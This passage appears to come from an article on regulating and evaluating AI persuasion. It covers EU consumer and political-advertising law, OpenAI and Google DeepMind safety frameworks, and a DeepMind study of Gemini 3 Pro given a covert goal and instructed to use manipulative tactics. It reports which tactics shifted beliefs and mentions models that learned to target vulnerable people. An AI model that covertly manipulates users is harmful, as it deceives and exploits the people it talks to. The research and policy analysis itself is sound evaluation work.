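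Denying a persuader personal data may not make it much less persuasive, since such data added little in the British experiments. Data protection would help more against a system that uses profiles to find vulnerable people.

EU consumer law may suit the example better than the AI Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that distort consumers' economic decisions, even if they cause no significant harm. It also allows regulators to judge a practice by its likely effect on a vulnerable group, if the trader could reasonably have foreseen that effect.

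Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising would not apply, because the chatbot is selling a subscription. Under the regulation, anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertisements must first get separate, explicit consent, and may not use profiling based on sensitive data. Advertisers must also name the sponsor and explain the main reasons a person is seeing the advertisement. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU when the main rules took effect in October 2025. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the regulation does not govern AI chatbots, so a campaign could lose targeted advertisements but still use a persuasive chatbot.

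### How AI companies treat the risk

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it said it would handle the risk through its terms of use, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring for misuse. A few months later it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code requires developers of the most capable models to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its description of the risk includes personalised targeting and influence exerted over many turns of conversation. OpenAI must therefore assess a risk closely related to the one it stopped tracking under its own framework.

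Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability thresholds for severe risks. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be likely to result. Persuading people in an experiment falls well short of this threshold, and the company judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it.

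In March 2026, Google DeepMind described the tests behind that judgement in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. The nine studies had 10,101 participants and covered public policy, investment and health supplements. Some participants talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version with the same goal but no such instructions, and the rest read one-sided information cards.

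In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions changed people's policy beliefs and actions about equally, and both generally had more effect than the cards. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change, perhaps because the model used them on people who were already resisting. Attacks on other groups were associated with more belief change.

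The results varied greatly by subject. The model was most effective in the investment task and least effective in the health task, where the version not instructed to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results in India often differed from those in Britain and the United States. A single test in one country could therefore make the same model look harmless or dangerous.

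Counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to measure how much influence a model has, although manipulative tactics may wrong people even when they fail. Measuring influence alone can't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. The researchers left highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future work, so their averages could miss selective manipulation like that learned by Williams and colleagues' models.
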